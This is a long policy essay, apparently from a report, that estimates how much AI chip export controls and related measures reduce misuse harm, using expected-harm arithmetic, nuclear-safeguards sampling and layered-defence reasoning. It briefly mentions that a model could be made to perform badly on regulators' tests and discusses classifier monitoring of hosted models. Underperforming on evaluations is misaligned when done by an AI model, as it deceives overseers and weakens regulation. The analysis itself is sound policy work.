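Attempts should be weighted by their expected harm. Suppose a control stops 95 attempts out of 100, all by amateurs with a 0.1 per cent chance of success each, and misses five by intelligence services with a 20 per cent chance each. Without the control, about 1.1 attempts would succeed on average. The control prevents fewer than 0.1 of those successes, or about 9 per cent of the expected harm if every success is equally harmful.

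It is also easy to count the same evasion twice. An evasion lowers *e* if the attacker still gets the controlled chips by other means, and raises *s* if the attacker does the harm without them. According to Aarne and Petrie, after the United States improved its definition of a controlled chip in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around the rules. The smugglers' customers still got the chips, so this belongs under *e*. Ansari mentions another tactic that belongs there, in which a customer refused by one cloud provider splits the work among several others.

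Displacement, *s*, depends on what share of attackers switch to another attack and how much harm they then do. If 40 per cent switch and do half as much harm as before, *s* is 0.2. It can exceed 1 if the substitute attack is more harmful than the one it replaces.

### Where the harm lies

The result depends heavily on the shares of harm. The next table keeps the same control and changes only *w*.

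| Large-scale AI misuse | Older hardware | Conventional means | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 6% |

In both the top and bottom rows, AI accounts for 98 per cent of the danger. The rows differ on whether the dangerous uses need many chips, and this difference makes the control worth more than seven times as much in one row as in the other.

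Uncertainty about the control itself matters less in this example. With the original shares, varying effectiveness against large-scale misuse from 0.4 to 0.9, and displacement from 0.5 to 0.1, gives reductions between 7 and 23 per cent. An engineering study could narrow that range without settling the argument over the control, because people mainly disagree about where the harm comes from.

That dispute is hard to settle because rare catastrophes can dominate expected harm. Suppose ordinary misuse kills 1,000 people a year, and large-scale AI misuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 9 million. The catastrophe then contributes 9,000 expected deaths a year, or 90 per cent of the total. If its chance is 1 in 100,000, it contributes 90 expected deaths, or 8 per cent, and no experiment can tell these two probabilities apart.

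Barnett and Scher attribute most of the danger to advanced AI, though they mainly fear that people will lose control of it, which is not misuse. They also expect developers to release highly capable open models, which they think would greatly increase the risk from malicious people. Much of that harm would fall outside the top row, because anyone could download the dangerous model and use it on older hardware, where a chip control has little effect. A person can therefore be very worried about AI misuse and still have good reason to expect little from this control.

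Officials may not need exact shares to decide. In the example, the reduction grows by about 5 percentage points for each tenth of the total harm that comes from large-scale AI misuse. If a 5 per cent reduction would justify the cost of the control, officials only have to judge whether large-scale misuse accounts for more than about a tenth of the expected harm.

A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain the people who supplied it are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more thorough approach. Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how much AI adds to each part of that risk, given evidence such as test scores, and how uncertain they are. A Monte Carlo simulation draws random values from the experts' ranges many times and calculates the total risk for each draw, which gives a spread of possible totals.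 Someone assessing a chip control could do the same with *w*, *c*, *e* and *s*, but the results would be no more reliable than the guesses used as inputs.

### What a count of blocked attempts misses

A control can reduce harm without blocking anyone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can help an attacker: raising the chance that an attack succeeds, allowing more attacks, or bringing larger and better-defended victims within reach. A shortage of chips can reduce each kind of help.

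Suppose a gang makes 1,000 attacks a year, 10 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly damage is $50 million. With fewer chips, the gang makes 600 attacks, 8 per cent succeed, and the average loss falls to $400,000 because the gang has to choose easier victims. The damage is now $19.2 million, a fall of 62 per cent, although the number of attacks fell by only 40 per cent. This reduction might not appear in a log of refused sales, since the gang may never have tried to buy more chips.

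Delay also has value. The formula in the discussion of how long protection lasts gives the length of the delay, but its value depends on what happens during that time. Suppose attackers with a certain ability would do one unit of harm a year for ten years, and a control keeps the ability from them for the first two. The control prevents 2 of the 10 units, or 20 per cent. Measured over the first two years alone, the same control would prevent all of the harm, so an estimate means little unless it states the period.

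Now suppose better defences will halve the yearly harm. If defenders will have them ready after two years whether or not anyone attacks, the ten-year total without the control is 6 units, from two years at full harm and eight at half. The control prevents the harm of the first two years, which is a third of the total. If defenders instead start work only after the first attacks and need two years from then, the control delays both the attacks and the defences. The total then falls from 6 units to 5, so the control prevents a sixth of the harm. In the model, these fractions go into *e*.

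Delay is worth more if the actors with the most compute use the time to build defences, as Aarne and Petrie expect. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to develop than to defend against. Both views could be right about different harms. A software company can repair a known flaw in weeks, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

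### Marginal risk

A long list of what criminals could do with a technology says little about how much it adds to their abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring marginal risk, meaning the extra risk that open-weight models create beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. Their analysis has six steps:

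1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that these six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong. A model that explains a fact about a dangerous virus adds little danger if the same fact is on Wikipedia. In a summary of the paper, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, criticises an MIT study for leaving out this kind of comparison with existing sources.

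In one of their two worked cases, they judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, because tools for this had existed for years and defenders used them too. In the other, fake sexual images of real people, they judged the added risk considerable because anyone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and good defences were hard to find.

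The judgement on software flaws is more than two years old. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence at the time that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The working Firefox attacks that researchers obtained from GLM-5.3 in 2026 give some reason to doubt that assumption, so someone should repeat the analysis and check whether it still holds.

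The same reasoning applies to chip sales. A company that buys 750 H100s and had none before can train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in four to five months. A company that buys the same chips but already rents that much compute only doubles its supply. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, better methods alone would give the second company the same gain in less than five months. A licensing officer who looks only at what 750 chips can do would treat the two sales as equally dangerous.

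Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal-risk analysis does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. The four-number model has both limitations. If a pathway is missing from the list, its share of the harm counts as zero, so the other shares are too high.

### Interrupting and stopping an attacker

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have a more established measure. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), from a US government laboratory's training course, defines it as:

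system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that enough guards reach the intruders before the intruders finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then stop them. In a worked example by Snell (2014), also of Sandia, the probability of interruption is 0.71 and the probability of neutralisation is 0.9, so the system's effectiveness is their product, 0.64. In another, the guards are certain to arrive in time but are badly outnumbered, so the probability of neutralisation and the system's effectiveness are both 0.06.

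An alarm is useful only if it leaves the guards enough time to respond. In Snell's example, intruders pass four points where sensors have a 10, 10, 60 and 10 per cent chance of detecting them. The chance that at least one sensor detects them is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 71 per cent. A fifth point has a 70 per cent chance of detection but adds no protection, because by then the intruders need only 105 more seconds to finish and the guards take 120 to arrive.

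The same calculation can estimate *e* for a control that works by detecting violations. Suppose a location check has an 80 per cent chance of exposing a smuggled cluster of chips within the first 30 days of a 100-day training run. If the authority can then refuse to renew the chips' operating licences, it might have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the run, which would make the control 72 per cent effective. If it can only ask an unfriendly government to raid the building, its chance might be 5 per cent, and the same location check would be only 4 per cent effective. Both versions are useless against a fine-tuning job that takes 75 minutes, because detection comes weeks too late.

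Verbal ratings can make a weak system look stronger than it is. Snell shows this with a system in which three steps must all succeed and each has a 55 per cent chance. If each step is rated "medium" and the system is given the lowest of the three ratings, it is also rated "medium". But the chance that all three steps succeed is 17 per cent, which is "very low" on the same scale. Readers can make the same mistake with policy papers that describe detection, attribution and enforcement as moderately likely.

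Sandia National Laboratories also scores a site by its weakest path, whereas the four-number model adds up all the pathways. By Sandia's rule, the control in the first table would score zero, since it does nothing about conventional attacks. That rule makes sense for a vault with one valuable object, where a well-informed thief will look for the easiest way in. It suits a society less well, because a fraudster who cannot get enough chips will not usually turn to bombing. But if every blocked attacker can switch to an equally harmful route, *s* is 1 on every line and the sum is also zero. How far the weakest-path rule applies therefore depends on how much displacement occurs.

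### Detection goals and the sampling of chips

Before planning inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Inspectors then work to a target, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of that amount within a certain time. Material that a state could turn into a bomb quickly needs more frequent checks than material that would take months.

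There is no agreed "significant quantity" of AI chips, and a single number would not work for every misuse, because the earlier examples range from one H100 to 145,000.

The amount determines how many items inspectors have to examine. The IAEA's basic formula is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number that must be missing or defective to make up the amount that matters, and β is the acceptable chance of detecting none of them. Suppose inspectors are responsible for 100,000 chips and want a 90 per cent chance of detection, so β is 0.1. They need to check only 230 chips to detect a loss of 1,000, but 20,568, about a fifth of the total, to detect a loss of ten.

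An inspector has to select a bad item and then recognise it, so the IAEA combines the probability of selection with the probability of identification. If inspectors recognise a problem 80 per cent of the time, the sample of 230 gives about an 84 per cent chance of detection instead of 90.

The same limits apply to Aarne and Petrie's plan to test one in every 1,000 finished flexHEG devices. If 1,000 devices are bad, the plan has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, assuming the tests detect every bad device they examine. That chance falls to 39 per cent if they detect only half.

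| Bad devices | Chance of catching at least one | Chance if tests recognise only half of bad devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against somebody who needs thousands of compromised chips to train a model in secret, but almost no defence against a thief of model weights, who may need only one. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten compromised devices, inspectors would have to test about 26 per cent of the factory's output. Aarne and Petrie want the tests to include detailed imaging of chips, but they expect this to be expensive enough that inspectors would use it on only part of the sample.

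A single figure such as 63 per cent hides this difference. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers at the IAEA and several US institutions, estimates the probability of detection for diverted amounts from zero to two significant quantities. An official assessing a chip control should ask for a similar range of estimates.

Inspectors also face an opponent who reacts to them. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* models inspection as a game in which the inspectorate tries to maximise the probability of detection and its opponent tries to minimise it. The inspectorate responds by randomising its visits, since an opponent who can predict them will divert material somewhere else. A detection rate measured before smugglers have learned the schedule is therefore likely to be too high.

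Inspectors can meet a detection goal that is poorly set. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of the plutonium needed for a simple fission weapon. All are below the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms. That figure includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But if 8 kilograms is too high, inspectors could meet their target every year and still miss enough plutonium for a bomb. A chip inspectorate that aimed to detect 750 H100s would have the same problem with a biological model that needs 29.

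### When two layers protect no better than one

Aarne and Petrie would combine the sampling with other protections, including sending devices to customers at random. Suppose an attacker slips ten bad devices into production and buys 1 per cent of the factory's output. The ten have a 99 per cent chance of escaping the tests, but the attacker has only about a 10 per cent chance of receiving any of them. The attacker's overall chance of success is therefore slightly less than 10 per cent, with random assignment providing nearly all of the protection.

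Multiplying is correct only if the layers fail independently. Consider two layers that each stop 70 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets through both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the second layer fails whenever the first does, 30 per cent get through, and the second layer might as well not exist. The general rule is:

share getting through = chance the first layer fails × chance the second fails when the first has failed

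If the first layer fails 30 per cent of the time, and the second fails 60 per cent of the time after the first has failed, 18 per cent of attackers get through. To calculate this, an analyst needs to know how often the second layer fails against attackers who have already beaten the first. Testing each layer separately does not provide that figure.

Layers that share a part can fail together. Ansari points out that a design with one guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. If the location check, the operating licence and the meter all run on that processor, an attacker who breaks it defeats all three, even though a policy paper might list them as separate layers.

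Two layers of protection can also fail together even if all they share is the attacker. Suppose 70 per cent of attempts come from amateurs, whom either layer will stop, and 30 per cent come from experts, whom neither will. In a test, each layer alone stops 70 per cent of attempts, and the two together still stop only 70 per cent. This is likely to be common with chip controls, because a state that can forge a customer's identity can probably also bribe a warehouse manager.

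Aarne and Petrie claim that their proposed factory safeguards provide "several, largely independent layers of detection". An attacker would have to alter manufacturing equipment while international observers watched, send the bad chips to a testing centre that was also compromised, and then avoid detection in the final sample. The claim is plausible because these obstacles are different and in different places, but it would be weaker if one intelligence service had recruited people at each of them.

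The same difficulty arises in ordinary site security. Snell combines two sensors with detection probabilities of 35 and 75 per cent into an 84 per cent chance that at least one works, which is correct if the sensors are independent. But computers increasingly run the sensors, and an intruder who can switch both off through the computer reduces that chance to zero. Gordon and Wyss (2005) examined ways of assessing how the computer system affects the protection of the whole site in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*.

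### Judging a control by its gaps or its successes

Chip controls can still have value when attackers can use gaming cards, buy smuggled chips or do without AI, although critics often cite these options as reasons to call the controls pointless. In the model, gaming cards lower coverage, smuggling lowers effectiveness, and conventional attacks account for a share of the harm that the control cannot affect. The example allows for all three, and the control still reduces expected harm by 16 per cent, or about 164 deaths if 1,000 are expected over five years. China's experience is similar in one respect, because it very probably has less compute than it would have had without the controls, even though smugglers supplied it with a great many chips.

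The critics are right when a single gap lets everyone through, as with published model weights or a downloadable program that defeats a chip's limits. The control then loses nearly all its effect on that pathway. Smuggled servers, by contrast, help only the people who receive them.

Supporters can make the opposite mistake and treat every seized shipment or refused licence as proof that people are safe. In the example, 84 per cent of the expected harm remains. Even if the control stopped every attempt at large-scale AI misuse that depended on the chips, with no displacement, more than 70 per cent of it would remain.

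False confidence can also cancel most of the benefit. Suppose officials who trust the control spend less on fraud prevention, software security and ordinary policing, and the harm remaining in the other two lines rises by a fifth. That adds almost 14 percentage points, so the overall reduction shrinks from 16 per cent to less than 3.

A percentage reduction also does not show whether the danger is rising. If expected harm doubles every year because models are improving, a control that removes 16 per cent of it keeps it below its starting level for only about three months. After that, expected harm is higher than it was just before the control took effect, though still lower than it would be without the control.

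## Deciding what to extend, add or leave alone

Officials who find a gap in a chip control can widen the control, use another measure or accept the risk. Widening the control makes sense if the attackers who evade it use hardware that officials could find and count. Another measure is better if the attack depends on a different chokepoint, such as a bank or a company that makes DNA. Accepting the risk is reasonable when every available measure would cost more than the harm it prevents. Officials who accept a risk should record the decision and set a date to review it, because dangerous capabilities keep getting cheaper.

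### How small a cluster to control

Aarne and Petrie would draw the line between data-centre chips and consumer chips. They propose using chipmakers' records to take a census of the data-centre chips that lack a flexHEG device. They would set the registration threshold fairly low, because a registry costs little and would make it easier to tighten the rules later.

Gaming cards would probably be exempt, because limits on new ones would burden trade and ordinary users while leaving existing cards in circulation. But governments would have to stop any one buyer from stockpiling cards, perhaps by asking distributors to show that a random sample went to ordinary customers. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or connect to one another at high speed, which would give makers a reason to sell more limited products, like today's games consoles.

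Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would control much smaller clusters. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and mainly want to prevent an AI system that could destroy humanity, though they expect their draft agreement to reduce misuse too. Its main limits are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
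- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model.
- Any other training above 10²² FLOP needs inspectors' approval and is open to monitoring.
- Anyone with linked chips equal to more than 16 H100s, in speed or in memory, must keep them in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working efficiently with 8-bit numbers, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do small training jobs, but a banned one would take impractically long. Scher and colleagues also considered enforcement when choosing the limit. They think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty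 below 100. Even so, they accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

The limit might have to fall much further. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, the limit would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about 2.5 years (ln(16) ÷ ln(3)) to give the same protection. If the yearly gain is sixfold, it would take about 18 months. They therefore also want to restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without that restriction, they expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually. They doubt anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

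Neither proposal would monitor home computers. They differ over the hardware between a gaming computer and a large data centre, because they make different assumptions about danger on a small scale. Aarne and Petrie rely on the actors with the most compute to defend everyone else, so a control only has to follow the best models as they improve. Scher and colleagues assume that one sufficiently capable model could be disastrous wherever it was, even if somebody else had a better one. The number of unmonitored chips therefore matters to them, even if those chips are a small share of the world's total.

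The earlier examples show how much the stricter limits would do about misuse.

| Example | Treatment under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training Evo 2 (2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption |
| Training Evo 1 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | Allowed with approval |
| Running 10,000 agents on 75 or more H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on one H100 | No approval needed |
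| Running Kimi K2.5 on eight A100s | No monitoring |
| Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on sixteen A100s | No monitoring, because their 1,280 gigabytes of memory exactly equal the limit |

The draft would catch biological models that most current thresholds miss, but it would not catch someone who fine-tunes or runs a published model on an old server. Scher and colleagues say that stopping people from using already released weights isn't feasible, and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. A limit on small clusters is therefore most useful before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

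Exempting gaming cards from controls on misuse seems right, although Aarne and Petrie's assumption that small actors will lack powerful model weights is already doubtful. A registry of older data-centre chips looks worthwhile because it is cheap and covers hardware that could run many agents. Lowering the threshold to 16 H100s is hard to justify by misuse alone.

### Matching other measures to the gaps

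Nobody can withdraw published weights, so developers have to decide which weights to release and have to protect the rest from theft. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. If the limit were 1 megabyte per second, copying 500 gigabytes would take almost six days, long enough for staff to notice. Anthropic did not claim that these protections would stop the most capable states.

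The main weakness of withholding a model is that another developer may publish an equally good one months later. *Small models, big threats* (2026) discusses judging models by what they can do in tests instead of the compute behind them, which would bring small but dangerous models under the rules. It also warns that a dishonest developer could make a model perform badly on the regulator's tests.

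For hosted models and rented chips, the supplier can check customers' identities and watch for suspicious use. Anthropic's discovery of the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 is good evidence that monitoring can work, though some intrusions had already succeeded by then.

Monitoring also produces many false alarms. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 are malicious. A classifier (a program that flags suspicious requests) catches 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Staff then have 90 real cases among about 10,000 false alarms. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests combining such flags with sudden jumps in computing use, and making allowances for verified users with a legitimate purpose. If half of the flagged attackers and 2 per cent of the flagged innocent customers show a jump, staff have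 45 real cases and about 200 false alarms. They can investigate that many, but they now miss half of the attackers the classifier caught, including anyone who needs only one dangerous answer and so never causes a jump.

Chatham House recommends checking who uses leading models through the cloud, restricting what they can ask and at what scale, and setting compute thresholds for training. It expects the three measures together to be much harder for adversaries to get round. But someone with a convincing false identity may get past more than one of them.

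Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software had missed many computer-generated variants of dangerous proteins. After an update, it caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins. The result shows that AI can weaken a defence and that the defence's makers can repair it. But if screening is voluntary, a determined buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes DNA screening among current efforts to build resilience against AI, and describes those efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

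The obvious defence against cyberattacks is to find and repair software flaws sooner. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a contest for programs that do this automatically. The finalists' programs found 54 flaws planted for the contest and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But users aren't protected until they install a repair, and the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 exploited that delay. Some factories and hospitals run old software for years because updating it would mean stopping the machines.

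Countering drones calls for air defence and sanctions on ordinary electronics. Such sanctions made Russian arms production more expensive but did not prevent it. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO jets shot down only a few, using missiles that cost many times as much as the drones. Ukraine has since built large numbers of interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. These make defence cheaper, but a defender still has to protect every city because the attacker can choose which one to strike.

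Police can pursue people who commit fraud or make abuse images, whatever hardware they use. In February 2025 a Europol-supported operation led to 25 arrests over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Investigators said a lack of national laws on such material made their work harder. In October 2025 US prosecutors moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin from the head of a Cambodian business group, whom they accuse of running scam centres with forced labour. Both cases came after a great deal of harm, which is the usual weakness of policing. Banks can act earlier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, as is done to detect card fraud.

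### Using the delay to build defences

Most of these measures take time to put in place, and chip controls can sometimes provide that time. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use such a delay to prepare instead of trying to deny dangerous AI to everyone indefinitely. She distinguishes controls on whichever models are most advanced at the time from controls on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Chip controls can keep targeting the most advanced models, but a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper to develop, so a control on it has to cover more and more people.

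Toner compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could track it at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

She calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Her point about preparation can be put as a simple sum:

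unprotected time = time defenders need − (advance warning + buffer)

Suppose defenders need 18 months to prepare for a dangerous model, and open models match it in seven. If work starts when the dangerous model appears, people are unprotected for 11 months. A forecast that gives six months' warning cuts that gap to five months, and a control that also delays the open models by three months cuts it to two. If nobody starts work, the control only postpones the danger.

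Toner therefore supports early-warning tests and short delays in releasing powerful open models. She suggests using the time gained to train the operators of power and water systems, build the best models into defensive software, and stockpile masks, though she offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The later trial with 153 novices found no clear evidence of such help from mid-2025 models, so her warning may have come early.

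*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for defences by dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Chip controls act mainly on the first two stages. Adaptation covers the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, governments could avoid some attacks on infrastructure through international agreements on bringing attackers to justice. Operators could defend against attacks by sharing information about them, and limit the damage with spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. The paper does not claim that these measures are the best ones.

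Spare equipment and repair plans help whether the attacker used H100s, a gaming card or no AI at all. They can therefore lower the harm on every line of the reduction model, while a chip control mostly affects one.

The main objection is that attackers may keep the advantage in some fields however long defenders have to prepare, which Barnett and Scher argue about biological weapons. According to *Small models, big threats*, this may be true even if public institutions have far more compute than the attackers. Scher and colleagues add that defenders who would eventually win may still suffer attacks before they are ready. Toner partly agrees, because AI might advance too fast for defenders to keep up, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking.

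This objection is strongest in biology, and it limits what preparation can achieve. But it supports chip controls less than it seems to, because a weapon that nobody can defend against will be just as dangerous after the delay they provide. It better supports lasting restrictions on the particular data and materials an attacker needs. Besides vaccines, defences include masks and air filters, which work against many pathogens before anyone has identified them and which governments can buy in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) says that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly crucial "in the coming months".

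### What wider control costs

How much a control harms privacy depends heavily on whose hardware it covers. A register of large data centres reveals little about private people, while a register of home computers would reveal a great deal. Checks on what a chip computes intrude even more. Ball describes them as a security weakness at best and a means of government surveillance at worst. To support the backdoor objection, he points out that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through wiretapping systems that US law had required.

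Controls also tend to expand. Ball recounts how the Biden administration began with tight restrictions on a narrow range of products for China. As buyers found ways around them, the administration expanded the rules within about two years to cover large clusters of chips worldwide. Anyone judging a proposed rule should therefore also consider the broader rule likely to follow when people evade it.

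Both the rules and their instability hurt trade. The Standard reports that Nvidia said in July 2026 that proposed limits on shipments to South-East Asia could have "a material impact on our business". Chatham House stresses the uncertainty for countries that supply or buy the technology. President Trump scrapped a worldwide chip rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some chips while adding a 25 per cent tariff. Congress was trying to tighten the controls at the same time. Governments that cannot predict US policy have a reason to build AI systems that depend less on American companies.

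China has an even stronger reason to seek alternatives to American chips. Ball thinks the controls led it to redouble its investment in chips, and that further controls will add to the incentive. The United States will no longer be able to use its chips as leverage over a country once that country can buy good ones elsewhere. Huawei's small output suggests this is still some way off, but losing that leverage would weaken every later use of chip controls, including against more serious dangers.

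Whoever approves computing work gains power over the people who need it. Under the draft agreement, inspectors from the United States and China would both have to give written approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a model the size of Evo 1 would need the consent of two foreign governments and would have to show inspectors its code and data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse but think that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be worse. That argument can justify severe restrictions only for someone who shares their estimate of the danger, and it would not justify them as a way to stop fraud.

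The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. The limits were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Large clusters of H100s are also hard to get, unlike gaming cards.

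### A worked decision: location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act can serve as an example because Congress has yet to pass it and its versions differ. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes a 2025 version that would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. The House committee's later version, which would accept inspections instead, would also require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Suppose an official whose only aim is to prevent misuse has to recommend one of these versions.

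Location checks could hinder a hostile developer who depends on smuggled chips, but they would not affect published models, gaming cards, hosted accounts or drones. In the invented example from the reduction model, the control stops 70 per cent of the large-scale attempts that depend on the chips. If it would stop 60 per cent without the checks, they reduce total expected harm by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 2 percentage points. The benefit is small, but the cost should be too, since Nvidia already has suitable software. A benefit this small would not justify an expensive new security device in every chip.

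The official could reasonably recommend the following:

1. Extend: require an automatic location check on every exported data-centre AI chip, and send inspectors when chips stop responding. Stop further sales to a buyer who cannot explain the silence.
2. Add: reward people who report smuggling. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would give them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This improves enforcement without putting any more owners under control.
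3. Leave alone: exempt gaming cards, and do not require remote off-switches while governments disagree about who should control them.
4. Limit the cost: collect a chip's approximate location but nothing about its work, and end the rule after three years unless Congress renews it.

The official should also name in advance the signs that would prompt a revision. The numbers below are illustrative.

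| Sign | Revision |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips cost less than 10 per cent more than legal ones | Find out how buyers get them before adding more checks |
| Inspectors find chips abroad that had passed the location check | Consider tamper-resistant hardware for the riskiest destinations |
| Inspectors cannot explain half of the silent chips within 60 days | Hire more inspectors or limit the rule to riskier buyers |
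| An open-weight model gains an ability that the rule was meant to deny | Stop counting that harm as prevented, and spend more on defences |
| Huawei's output passes 10 per cent of the US total | Lower the estimate of coverage, and reconsider whether the rule is worth keeping |
| An agency uses the location data for another purpose | Suspend collection until Congress has reviewed it |
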